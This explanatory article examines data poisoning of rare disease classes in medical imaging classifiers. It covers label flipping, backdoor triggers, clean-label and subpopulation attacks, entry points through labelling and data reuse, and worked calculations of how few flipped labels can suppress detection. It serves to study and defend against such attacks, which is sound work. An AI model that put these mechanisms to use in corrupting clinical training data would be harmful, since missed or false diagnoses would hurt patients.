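# Poisoning Rare Classes in Medical Imaging Datasets

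## What is data poisoning, and why are some diseases rare in imaging datasets?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. In medical imaging, the model is usually a classifier, a program that takes an image such as a chest X-ray and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Developers train classifiers on collections of past images with known diagnoses, and these collections are imbalanced. One diagnosis may have thousands of labelled images (a common class) while another has only a hundred (a rare class). The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

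The difference in class size matters for security because a fixed number of corrupted examples makes up a much larger share of a small class than of a large one. This alone does not establish whether small classes are easier to attack in practice.

### How an image classifier learns

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each training image, the network produces a score for each class, a loss function measures how far those scores are from the label, and the training algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After several passes over the whole dataset, the network tends to give an image the label that most training images with similar features had.

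*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a security analysis from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes how developers train and test a neural network. The developer alternates training with checks on validation data until the network reaches the required performance, then measures it on a test set that must be independent of the training set. The network is used on new patients only after this test.

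In the training loop, the label is the only information about the correct diagnosis, so the algorithm cannot detect a wrong label. It shifts the weights toward the wrong answer just as it would toward the right one.

### What an attacker can change

An attacker with access to the training data can change the labels, the images or both.

Label flipping changes the labels but not the images. An omission flip relabels a rare-class image as common, which trains the model to miss the disease, and a false-alarm flip relabels a common-class image as rare, which trains the model to detect the disease where it is absent. The flip fraction, *f*, is the share of a class's training images whose labels the attacker has changed.

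To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a chosen pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and usually changes their labels to the one the model should later produce. The trained model returns that label whenever the trigger appears and otherwise behaves largely normally. Natural images almost never contain the trigger, as Berghoff and colleagues point out, so accuracy on an ordinary test set barely changes.

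In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images slightly to shift the features the network computes from them, but a radiologist would still agree with each image's label. Checking labels by eye therefore offers little protection.

A subpopulation attack is defined by its target and can use any of these techniques. It aims to reduce performance on one kind of case or patient while preserving it everywhere else. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that fails only on stop signs. The failures affect a small fraction of the test set, so a developer who looks at overall accuracy may not notice them. Cases of a rare disease form such a subpopulation because they already make up a small fraction of the test set.

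All of these attacks differ from altering an image at the time of diagnosis, which leaves the model unchanged. In that case, the attacker crafts one input (an adversarial example) that the model misreads, and the damage is limited to that image. Poisoning changes the model itself, so an omission flip made during training can affect patients scanned years later without further action by the attacker. Backdoors involve both stages, because the attacker plants the response during training and a later image must contain the trigger to activate it.

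### Class counts in skin and chest datasets

The best-documented counts come from dermatoscopy, in which a doctor photographs a skin lesion through a magnifying device. In *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) assembled 10,015 such images from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. They also counted the images in the ISIC archive, the main public collection of these images, as of February 2018, before adding their own.

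| Diagnosis | HAM10000 | from Queensland | from Vienna | ISIC archive, Feb 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus (mole) | 6,705 | 803 | 5,902 | 11,861 |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 342 | 771 | 1,019 |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 490 | 609 | 575 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 296 | 218 | 33 |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 327 | 295 | 32 | 2 |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 3 | 139 | 15 |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 30 | 85 | 7 |

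The Vienna column combines three image series that Tschandl and colleagues list separately. HAM10000 has an imbalance ratio of about 58 (6,705 nevi to 115 dermatofibromas). In the older archive the ratio was above 5,900, with two images in the smallest class. Twenty wrong labels would amount to 17% of the dermatofibroma images in HAM10000 and 0.3% of the nevi. The shortage of dermatofibromas is probably a little worse than it looks, because the dataset includes several photographs of some lesions at different magnifications, so the 115 images may show fewer than 115 dermatofibromas.

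Chest X-ray datasets are far larger but no more balanced. CXR-LT is a series of public competitions in classifying chest X-rays whose findings follow a long-tailed distribution, meaning a few findings are very common and many are rare. The second edition, described in *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025), used 377,110 X-rays labelled with 45 findings, including 258,871 for training. Nine findings each appeared in more than 10% of the training images (over 25,000), while 16 each appeared in fewer than 1% (under 2,600).

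The latest edition includes rarer findings than earlier ones. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) sort findings by frequency, into bands that run from above 10% to below 0.1%. In their 142,928 training images, a common finding would therefore have more than 14,000 examples and a very rare one fewer than 143, at least a hundredfold difference. The test sets have even fewer examples. The organisers enriched the external one with rare findings, yet only three of its 79 images showed infarction and one showed osteopenia.

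These figures understate the real tail because a benchmark counts only the findings on its list. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings. If an X-ray in the 2026 training set shows only an abnormality outside the 30 listed findings, it is labeled zero for all 30, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a row of zeros does not mean the chest is normal.

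### Why the small classes stay small

Disease frequency explains a good part of why some diseases are rare in imaging datasets. Holste, Wang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray* that a few common chest diseases have enough cases for large-scale analysis, while most diseases are infrequent. They built a strongly uneven benchmark by searching radiology reports for five more findings, such as air in the abdominal cavity, and did not have to remove cases from any class to make it uneven.

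But common diseases can also be rare in a dataset. Actinic keratosis is a common consequence of sun damage, yet the ISIC archive held only two images in its class, while more than 90% of the archive's images showed moles or melanomas. According to Tschandl and colleagues, such limits in the available datasets led earlier studies to focus on distinguishing melanomas from moles. Selection rules can also keep a class small. For example, HAM10000 includes only pigmented lesions, which excludes many actinic keratoses because they commonly lack pigment.

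Referral patterns explain much of the rest. The Vienna department is a specialist centre that follows high-risk patients, many of whom have large numbers of moles, and 3,720 of the 3,954 images in one of its three series show nevi. The Queensland practice provides primary care in a region with a very high rate of skin cancer, and its patients have severe chronic sun damage. As a result, 90% of the actinic keratosis and Bowen's images in HAM10000 came from Queensland and 98% of the vascular lesions from Vienna. A small class can therefore depend almost entirely on one site's camera, records and labelling habits, so a problem at that site can affect most of the class.

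When a disease is also rare in the population, referrals scatter patients' records across hospitals. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used text records rather than images, but its patient histories show the problem. Of 113 patients with confirmed rare diseases at two Beijing hospitals, about 96% had first sought help elsewhere, and on average nearly four years passed between the first symptom and a doctor's suspicion of the right diagnosis. Scans taken before then are presumably stored in several archives, some under an earlier, wrong diagnosis.

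Pooling those archives would help, but privacy rules slow it down. Teams that wanted the CXR-LT 2024 images had to prove they held the necessary credentials, and the organisers approved 61 of 96 applications. For the 2026 edition, Dong and colleagues moved to different source datasets, partly because of new restrictions on access to the earlier one, and their participants could not redistribute the images. Such rules probably hinder the collection of rare classes more, because a hospital can often fill a common class from its own records, while a rare class needs contributions from many hospitals.

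The last constraint is expert labelling. Lin and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive for radiologists to annotate a whole training set by hand, and the 2026 figures support this. The 142,928 training images have labels derived from reports, while the roughly 3,000 images in the main development and test sets have labels reviewed by radiologists. Rare findings also take more effort per image. When two radiologists independently read 159 candidate X-rays for six rare findings, they disagreed on 53, and a third had to decide. In dermatology, the best evidence is a tissue sample, and pathology confirmed 53.3% of the HAM10000 images. The other labels rely on follow-up, a specialised form of microscopy, or two experts giving the same benign diagnosis.

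### How bad data could enter

Berghoff and colleagues sort the points of entry for poisoning by how the developer obtained the data. A developer who collects images from scratch has to trust the staff or contractors who label them by hand, the software that labels them automatically, and the systems that carry and store the files. A developer who takes over an existing dataset inherits any corruption already in it. Cryptographic checks can show that nobody altered the files in transit, but not that the files were correct originally. A pretrained network, which a developer downloads and then adapts, carries the same risk in another form. Eight of the nine leading entries in CXR-LT 2024 relied on pretraining.

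The software route has the firmest evidence, although that evidence concerns unintentional errors. Large chest X-ray datasets get their labels from programs that search radiology reports for mentions of each finding. Lin and colleagues compared one such rule-based program with six annotators who had read 406 reports. The program's precision, the share of its positive labels that the annotators confirmed, averaged 0.711 over 26 findings. It was only 0.161 for lung lesions and 0.191 for pneumonia, meaning that about four in five positive pneumonia labels in this sample were wrong. The language model GPT-4o did better on average (0.786) and on pneumonia (0.435), but got none of its lung-lesion labels right. With 406 reports spread over 26 findings, some of these figures must rest on a handful of cases, so the individual values are less reliable than the overall spread.

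A wrong positive label of this kind has the same form as a false-alarm flip. If a report leaves out something visible in the image, the result has the same form as an omission flip, because any finding without a positive label gets a zero. Later datasets can inherit these errors. The organisers of CXR-LT 2026 reused the labels published by the original dataset's creators instead of extracting new ones from the Spanish reports behind their training images, and Dong and colleagues list the inherited ambiguity among the sources of noise. One radiologist then mapped the old categories onto the 30 new ones. A mistake in such a mapping affects every image in the category, whether the category is rare or common.

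Automated labelling and the reuse of public datasets have been shown to introduce wrong labels in bulk. Deliberate attacks through either route appear in the literature mostly as hypothetical scenarios, as do attacks by a dishonest annotation contractor or an insider with access to the image archive, and attacks on a hospital that retrains its model on newly collected scans without checking them. For training shared between hospitals, researchers have simulated a malicious participant. Experimenters generally put the corrupted examples into the training set themselves, so their results show the effects of bad data but not how hard it would be to insert.

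These scenarios are not based on any documented poisoning of a clinical imaging dataset. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes its own scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". That is weak evidence that no poisoning has occurred, because a threat analysis is not a search of incident records, and ordinary label noise, which Berghoff and colleagues put as high as 30% in some datasets, would easily hide a modest number of deliberately flipped labels.

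### Measuring a classifier's performance

Judging the damage from poisoning requires a few standard measures. The table gives invented results for a classifier that screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

| Classifier's result | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Negative | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

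Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model classifies correctly, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies correctly, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here only 80 of 575, or 14%. It is low because the disease is rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 800 true positives and 450 false positives, for a positive predictive value of 64%.

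Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is nearly useless for a rare disease. The classifier in the table reaches 94.9%, but a program that called everyone healthy would reach 99%. On HAM10000, a program that labeled every image "nevus" would be right 67% of the time. The review *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* therefore advises against relying on accuracy alone for that dataset.

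Sensitivity and specificity depend on a threshold, the score above which a result counts as positive, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1.0 to perfect ranking. If a diseased patient scores 0.7 and four healthy patients score 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the diseased patient outranks three of the four and the AUROC is 0.75. The table does not contain enough information to calculate AUROC, because it records only whether each person scored above the threshold.

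A model can have a good AUROC and still detect disease poorly. One entry in CXR-LT 2026 had a mean AUROC of 0.859 but a mean sensitivity of 6.1% at the competition's fixed threshold. AUROC also tends to make a model look better than it is when healthy cases vastly outnumber diseased ones. The 495 false alarms in the table are 5% of the healthy people but 86% of the positive results. The organisers of both recent CXR-LT editions therefore ranked entries by mean average precision, which summarises how many of the positive results are correct as the threshold changes, then averages across findings with equal weight. The winning entry of 2024 scored 0.567 on findings present in more than 10% of training images and 0.136 on those present in fewer than 1%, with no attacker involved. Part of that drop comes from the measure itself, because a model that ranked images at random would score roughly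 the finding's frequency.

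## How do a few wrong labels change what a model expects?

In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 images, 100 show a rare disease. An attacker makes 30 omission flips, so 70 images still carry the rare label and the flip fraction *f* is 30%. The class prior, which is the probability a model gives the disease before it uses the image, falls from 1% to 0.7%. All figures for this example are calculations, not experimental results.

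Classifiers weigh evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the disease is present to the probability that it is absent. On that scale, the fall of 0.3 percentage points lowers the prior by about 0.36. In a class of 5,000 images, 30 flips would also lower the label's share by 0.3 points, but its log-odds would fall by only about 0.01.

| Effect of 30 omission flips | Class of 100 images | Class of 5,000 images |
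|---|---|---|
| Flip fraction | 30% | 0.6% |
| Class prior | 1% → 0.7% | 50% → 49.7% |
| Shift in log-odds | −0.36 | −0.01 |
| Posterior for an unmistakable case | 1.00 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 0.994 |

The posterior for an unmistakable case of the rare disease falls by 30 points, a hundred times as far as the prior.

### Label frequency, posterior and features

"Reshaping a model's prior" can mean changing how often a label appears, the model's posterior for images that look like the disease, or the image features the model associates with the class.

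The change in label frequency accounts for little of the damage. If the attacker deleted the 30 images instead of relabelling them, the prior would again be about 0.7%. A clean posterior (the posterior a model would learn from correct labels) of 0.6 would fall to 0.51, and one of 0.99 would fall only to 0.986. Relabelling lowers them further, to 0.42 and 0.69, because the 30 images stay in the dataset and count as evidence that this appearance is harmless.

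A network's earlier layers turn an image into features such as colours and textures, and its last layer ties those features to classes. Wrong labels can change which features are useful, but this effect is harder to measure. In HAM10000, for example, three omission flips could remove Queensland's few vascular lesions from their class and leave Vienna as its only source. The look of images from Vienna's cameras might then become evidence for the diagnosis.

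Some evidence suggests that label noise does more damage to the step from hidden features to class scores than to the features themselves. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) examined networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. In large networks, hidden features learned from clean labels and from moderately noisy ones were almost equally informative, but noise increased the amount of information lost between those features and the class scores. Neither dataset contains medical images or a rare class.

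### Omission flips spread at random

The effect on the posterior has an exact formula when there are two classes and the attacker picks rare-class images at random. Let *p* be the clean posterior for some image. Among images that look like it, a share *p* show the disease, and a share 1 − *f* of those keep the rare label. No healthy image has that label. The share of these images labelled rare is therefore the product of the two, and an ideal model learns to output exactly that share:

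learned posterior = (1 − *f*) × clean posterior

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) contains the first published proof of this result. The paper addressed a different problem, a protein database that listed only some members of a category, but a missing positive label has the same effect as an omission flip.

With *f* = 0.3, a borderline image with a clean posterior of 0.6 scores 0.42, so the model misses it at a threshold of 0.5. An image now needs a clean posterior above 0.71 to cross that threshold. Unmistakable cases still cross it, with a score of 0.7. But at *f* = 0.5, no image can score above 0.5, so the ideal model stops reporting the disease. In the running example, reaching *f* = 0.5 takes 50 wrong labels, or 0.5% of the dataset.

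The ranking of the images survives all of this. Multiplying every posterior by the same number leaves their order unchanged, and AUROC depends only on order. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this for class-dependent label noise in general, meaning noise in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. If the attacker also makes false-alarm flips in a share *g* of the common class, the formula becomes:

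learned posterior = (1 − *f* − *g*) × clean posterior + *g*

As long as *f* + *g* < 1, an image with a higher clean posterior also has a higher learned posterior.

A new threshold can therefore restore the lost sensitivity. With *f* = 0.3, a threshold of 0.35 gives exactly the decisions that 0.5 gave before the attack. Elkan and Noto demonstrated a similar correction on simulated data with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points. They hid 80% of the positive labels, leaving 20%. They estimated the remaining share at 19.3% from 20 labelled examples and used that estimate to rescale the predicted probabilities. The corrected classifier closely matched one trained on all the labels wherever both kinds of point were dense.

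However, someone has to suspect the flips and estimate *f*. In the ideal case, the highest score reveals *f* if some images are unmistakable. For example, a highest score of 0.7 implies *f* = 0.3. This is much less reliable with few rare images. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a thesis on making classifiers' probabilities accurate, reports no known method for estimating flip rates from imbalanced data.

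Setting the threshold at the label frequency requires no estimate of *f*. Before the attack, the model flags images with a posterior above 1%, and afterwards it flags those above 0.7%. These are the same images, because every posterior has shrunk by the same factor. This threshold minimises balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Menon and colleagues give strong evidence that balanced error is essentially the only measure with this immunity to arbitrary label corruption. However, a hospital may not want a model that flags every image with more than a 1% chance of disease.

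### Omission flips concentrated on one appearance

Now suppose that 35 of the 100 rare-class images show an early stage of the disease, which looks different from the later ones, and that all 30 flips fall on those 35. The prior is still 0.7% and the flip fraction for the whole class is still 30%, but 86% of the early-stage images carry the common label.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extended the formula to such cases by letting the flip fraction *f* depend on the image. For early-stage images, 1 − *f* is one seventh, so a clean posterior of 0.9 falls to 0.13, while for later-stage images it stays at 0.9.

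No single threshold can restore the model's old decisions, because early-stage images would need a threshold of about 0.07 and all others would need 0.5. If the hospital applied 0.07 to every image, the model would also flag images without early-stage features whose clean posterior is just above 0.07, and 13 in 14 of those are healthy. AUROC also falls, because an image with a clean posterior of 0.2 and no early-stage features now ranks above an early-stage image with a clean posterior of 0.9.

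This calculation assumes that the network can distinguish the early stage from the rest of the class without a label for it. An experiment on everyday photographs suggests that networks can do this. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to sort images into animals and objects after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. Although no training label identified the cats, the network misclassified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set and left other animals largely unaffected. A simpler network that could not reliably distinguish cats from dogs did not show this pattern. An attack on early-stage images would presumably work only if they also looked distinct to the network, and 35 examples may or may not be enough for it to learn the difference.

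Honest labelling errors are often concentrated too, but on difficult images. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. The 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues proves that images can still be ranked correctly despite such errors, under conditions that broadly require errors to be most frequent where the diagnosis is least certain. If the only errors are omission flips, the ranking is preserved when the flip rate depends only on the clean posterior and never rises with it. For example, if images with a clean posterior of 0.6 lose half their rare labels and images at 0.9 lose a tenth, their learned posteriors are 0.30 and 0.81, which are still in the right order. Flips aimed at the early stage violate this condition because two images with the same clean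 posterior have very different flip rates.

Even accidental label errors affect thresholds more than rankings. If diseased and healthy images of the same appearance are equally likely to be mislabeled, a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right decisions, but the 2016 paper shows that any other threshold needs a correction that varies from image to image. Screening for a rare disease often requires a low threshold, such as 0.1. That threshold would have to rise to 0.26 for images of an appearance that is mislabeled 20% of the time, but would stay at 0.1 for images of an appearance that is never mislabeled.

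*Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* reports an experiment on a widely used medical imaging dataset. Systematic label errors, in which a reader consistently interprets images differently, produced less predictive models than random errors did. Missed cases can also be concentrated in one group without an attacker. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) analyses how this happens in clinical data. If doctors test one group of patients less often and the records count untested patients as healthy, more of that group's true cases are labelled negative.

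### False-alarm flips

In the opposite attack, 30 of the 9,900 common-class images receive the rare label. The rare class grows to 130 images, 23% of them mislabeled, and the prior rises from 1% to 1.3%. Its log-odds rise by about 0.27, which is not much smaller than the shift from omission flips.

Yet if the attacker picks the images at random, the posteriors hardly change. The flipped labels come from a large class, so *g* is only 0.3%. A healthy image's posterior rises from zero to 0.003, and a borderline image's rises from 0.6 to 0.601, because 329 correctly labelled healthy images outweigh each mislabelled one. The change in label frequency is therefore a poor guide to the damage, since two attacks can change the prior by similar amounts and have very different effects on diagnosis.

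Random false-alarm flips matter more at very low thresholds. If a screening programme follows up every image scored above 1%, the flips push images with a clean posterior of just over 0.7% past that threshold, and screening could produce many such images.

Wrong labels do the most damage when they are concentrated on healthy images that resemble the rare disease. Suppose 80 images share an ambiguous appearance and 20 of them show the disease. With correct labels, the model learns a 0.25 probability of disease for images like these. If an attacker relabels 30 of the 60 healthy images as diseased, 50 of the 80 have the disease label and the learned probability rises to 0.625. At a threshold of 0.5, the model goes from flagging none of these images to flagging all of them, and three-quarters of the alarms are false.

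A developer can also make things worse by choosing the threshold on data with the same wrong labels. Suppose a model ranks every diseased image above every healthy one, and the developer wants it to detect 90% of the 130 images labelled rare. That means detecting 117 images, but only 100 of the 130 show the disease, so at least 17 of the 30 mislabelled healthy images must score above the threshold. Because these 30 are a random sample of healthy images, about 57% of all healthy images will score above it too, and specificity drops to 43% even though the model's ranking is perfect. Wrong labels can also make a threshold stricter than it appears. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) gives an example in which a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate on corrupted labels has a much lower true rate.

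AUROC measured on corrupted labels is misleading in a similar way. According to a formula in a 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues, a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to score 0.81 if its test labels contained random false-alarm flips at the rate in the running example. With omission flips at the corresponding rate, it would appear to score 0.899, because only 30 of the 9,930 images labelled common are diseased. Omission flips are therefore harder to notice from AUROC.

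### Finite data and real networks

The formulas assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to output the exact share of each label for every image appearance. Elkan and Noto cite both requirements to explain why real classifiers only approximate the result.

The 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues bounds the loss in AUROC when the learned posteriors are imperfect. For a given amount of error in learning the corrupted labels, the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f* − *g*). In the running example, the 30 omission flips raise the bound by 43%, and the 30 random false-alarm flips raise it by 0.3%. In a class of 5,000, 30 omission flips raise it by 0.6%. The bound doesn't predict the actual loss, but these figures suggest that the same learning error could reduce AUROC more when random omission flips occur in a small class.

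Experiments on non-medical data in the same paper found modest losses. When 10% of positive labels were wrong, AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.973 on a dataset of spam emails and stayed at about 0.99 on handwritten digits. With 20% of positive and 40% of negative labels wrong, AUROC fell to 0.951 on the spam data and remained close to 0.99 on the digits. Losses were generally larger with smaller datasets and more wrong labels.

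Random flips can also spread unevenly in a small class. If ten of the 100 rare-class images share an unusual appearance, 30 random flips have about a 14% chance of hitting at least five of them. The learned posterior for that appearance could then be at most 0.5, as if the attacker had targeted those images. In a class of 5,000 with the same fraction of labels flipped, an appearance shared by 500 images would have practically no chance of losing half its labels.

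Having few examples of a class can also weaken methods meant to resist wrong labels. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes a method that reduces a label's influence when the model's prediction confidently contradicts it, but part of this protection requires another example with the same label in the batch of images being processed. With random batches of 64 from the running example, a healthy image with a false rare label would be the only image labelled rare in its batch about 44% of the time. A later section explains how up-weighting the rare class changes such calculations.

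Deep networks depart more seriously from the ideal because developers often train them until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. In the cat experiment, an ideal learner would give a clear cat picture a posterior of 0.7 for "animal" and classify it correctly. The real network misclassified about 30% of the test cats, as though it had picked each answer at random in proportion to the labels. Nakkiran and Bansal also relabelled a varying share of one class as another. An ideal learner would have made almost no extra errors until that share reached 50% and then failed completely, but the network's error rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels.

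If this carried over to the running example, the model would miss about 30% of cases, including obvious ones that the formula places well above the threshold. A new threshold would not necessarily recover them, because the errors would no longer come from the scores shrinking uniformly. The effect may not carry over fully, though. It disappeared when the experimenters stopped training before the network had fitted all the labels, and their photograph dataset has thousands of training images per class. With only 100 images, a network may not learn the disease well enough to reproduce the flip fraction, and may instead memorise individual images, as discussed in the next section.

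Label frequency also affects real networks more than the formula for random flips suggests. Nakkiran and Bansal trained several kinds of classifier on a dataset with between 500 and 5,000 images per class. On the test set, each classifier predicted every class at close to its frequency in the training data, even when up to 41% of the predictions were wrong. A similar network trained on the poisoned dataset in our example would predict the disease in about 0.7% of images.

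Earlier research found that models can fit wrong labels perfectly without losing test accuracy. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove that such models still become more vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the harm may not show up on ordinary test images.

Random label noise can change AUROC on chest X-rays. *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* trained networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays after making 0% to 32% of the labels wrong. AUROC was more sensitive to the noise on a dataset from two Korean hospitals than on two large public datasets, NIH and CheXpert, where it was lower to begin with. This may be because the public datasets already contained many errors from automated labelling, so the added ones made less difference.

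## Are smaller classes easier to poison?

The claim that small classes are easier to poison can mean that an attacker needs fewer wrong labels or needs to corrupt a smaller share of the class. Random omission flips stop an ideal model from predicting a class when they reach half of its labels, which is 50 flips in a class of 100 and 2,500 in a class of 5,000, so the smaller class is easier to poison here only in the first sense.

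The claim about numbers therefore follows from arithmetic, provided that the required share doesn't rise as classes shrink. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it rises, falls or stays constant. They used photographs of faces and everyday objects, census records and text, not medical images.

### Memorising isolated examples

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives the main theoretical reason to expect rare examples to be fragile. Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many groups of similar examples, a few of them frequent and most of them rare. Many of the rare groups contribute only one training example. In a dermatology dataset, for instance, only one image might show a dermatofibroma of a particular colour and texture.

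When the label of such an isolated example conflicts with all the labels around it, either the label is wrong or the example is the only member of a rare group. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) describes mislabelled samples and useful samples of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable during training. If most labels in the dataset are correct, learning the isolated label is the better choice, because a network that ignores it will misclassify future members of that group. Feldman concludes that a learner may need to memorise such labels to get close to the lowest achievable error. In this sense, a model has memorised a training example's label if it predicts that label for the example but probably wouldn't have done so had the example been left out of the training set.

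In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang estimated how individual training examples affect a network's predictions. The networks memorised outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that significantly improved accuracy on visually similar test images. Feldman and Zhang expect that limiting memorisation, for example by compressing the model or training it for less time, would reduce accuracy more for under-represented groups than for others. Early stopping, which removed the proportional errors in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, would therefore reduce accuracy on rare classes.

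An attacker can exploit the same dependence. Suppose a network classifies each appearance by a majority vote of the training images that share it. If only one training image has that appearance, flipping its label reverses the prediction for every future patient whose image shares it. If 101 training images have that appearance, the attacker must flip 51 labels. The table shows the results under this voting rule when an attacker flips 30% of labels at random.

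| Training images per appearance | Share of appearances with mostly wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 101 | under 0.01% |

This calculation could explain the claim about shares, because flipping the same fraction of labels does more damage when each appearance has few examples. However, the damage depends on how many training images show each appearance, which is only loosely related to class size. A class of 100 nearly identical images would be well protected, unlike a class of 5,000 images with many one-off appearances.

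*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings generalise to more typical datasets. Memorisation could even limit the damage. If a network fits one mislabelled image exactly but still classifies similar images correctly, the flip would affect almost nobody. The harm depends on whether the network extends the wrong label to the rest of the group.

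### A theorem for learners that decide group by group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) uses Feldman's model to study a learner that bases its answer for an example only on the training data from that example's group. The paper proves that if *n* training examples come from *k* groups, an attacker who adds at most *n*/*k* wrong examples has a better than even chance of changing what the learner produces. This is because the smallest group can't contain more than *n*/*k* examples, so the attacker can add one wrong example for each real one in that group.

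Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, proved a version for label flipping that applies to any group. There are two possible labels, and every example belongs to exactly one group. Group *i* makes up a share γᵢ of the population. A learner is δ-local if its predictions for any training example are distributed almost as they are for the example's whole group, with a difference of at most δ in the probability of any outcome. The theorem assumes that δ = 0, so the learner treats the whole group alike, and that it minimises the number of training errors. Under these assumptions, an attack that flips 2γᵢ*n* labels in group *i* causes misclassification with this probability:

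probability of success = 1 − exp(−9γᵢ*n*/5)

In the proof, the learner must give a whole group one answer and minimizes training errors, so it chooses the group's most common label. That label is wrong once the attacker has flipped more than half of the group's labels. The group's size varies by chance and is γᵢ*n* on average. The probability that it exceeds 4γᵢ*n* is at most exp(−9γᵢ*n*/5), and in any group smaller than 4γᵢ*n*, 2γᵢ*n* flips are more than half.

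For a group that makes up 1% of 10,000 images, the formula gives an attack of 200 label flips, but the group has only about 100 images. The theorem therefore allows more flips than an attacker who only changes labels could usually make. The proof needs only most of the group's labels to be wrong, which takes 51 flips in a group of exactly 100.

Under the theorem, the threshold is half of the group whatever its size, so a smaller group takes fewer wrong labels to poison, but not a smaller proportion. Gupta and colleagues think the same intuition probably holds when δ is small but not zero, though they don't prove it. Real networks don't fail as completely as the ideal learner. Even when Jagielski and colleagues added two wrong examples for every correct one, no group fell to zero accuracy.

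### Experiments that poison one group at a time

Jagielski and colleagues tested real networks by sorting images into 100 clusters, using features a network had computed from them. They then added wrongly labelled images from one cluster to the training set and measured errors on unseen images from that cluster. They set the amount of poison relative to the cluster's size, so adding one wrong image for every correct one makes half the cluster's labels wrong, and adding one for every two makes a third wrong.

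On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, 126 wrongly labelled images, equal to 0.5% of the 25,000 clean training images, raised the error rate on one cluster by 74 percentage points. On a face dataset used to classify gender, 29 wrongly labelled images, equal to 0.4% of the 7,000 clean images, raised the error rate on one cluster by 50 points. The attacks would be hard to detect from overall performance, because accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on faces across the five worst-hit clusters.

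These are the most extreme results among many small clusters. If the face cluster was as common in the test set as in the training set, it had about 25 test images, so a few of them could change the result substantially. The averages for the ten worst-hit clusters were lower but still large, at 52 points on CIFAR-10 and 33 on faces.

The experiments are strong evidence that a few dozen wrong labels can ruin performance on a small group. But those labels made up about half of each group's total, so the experiments don't show that a small share is enough. When a third of the labels were wrong, the error rate on the worst-hit CIFAR-10 cluster still rose by 43 points. As in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, errors built up well before half the labels were wrong.

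Jagielski and colleagues also varied the number of clusters from 50 to 400, which changes the average cluster size eightfold, and found little significant difference in the results. Since the amount of poison was always proportional to cluster size, this suggests that small clusters were about as vulnerable as large ones when the same share of labels was wrong.

Gupta and colleagues ran far more tests, with 1,626 poisoning experiments on three datasets. They defined groups by annotations such as age and hair colour instead of by clusters, and they flipped existing labels instead of adding examples. The models predicted income from census records, toxicity from internet comments, and gender from photographs of celebrities. The attacks flipped half or two-thirds of a group's labels, and up to 80% in the photographs.

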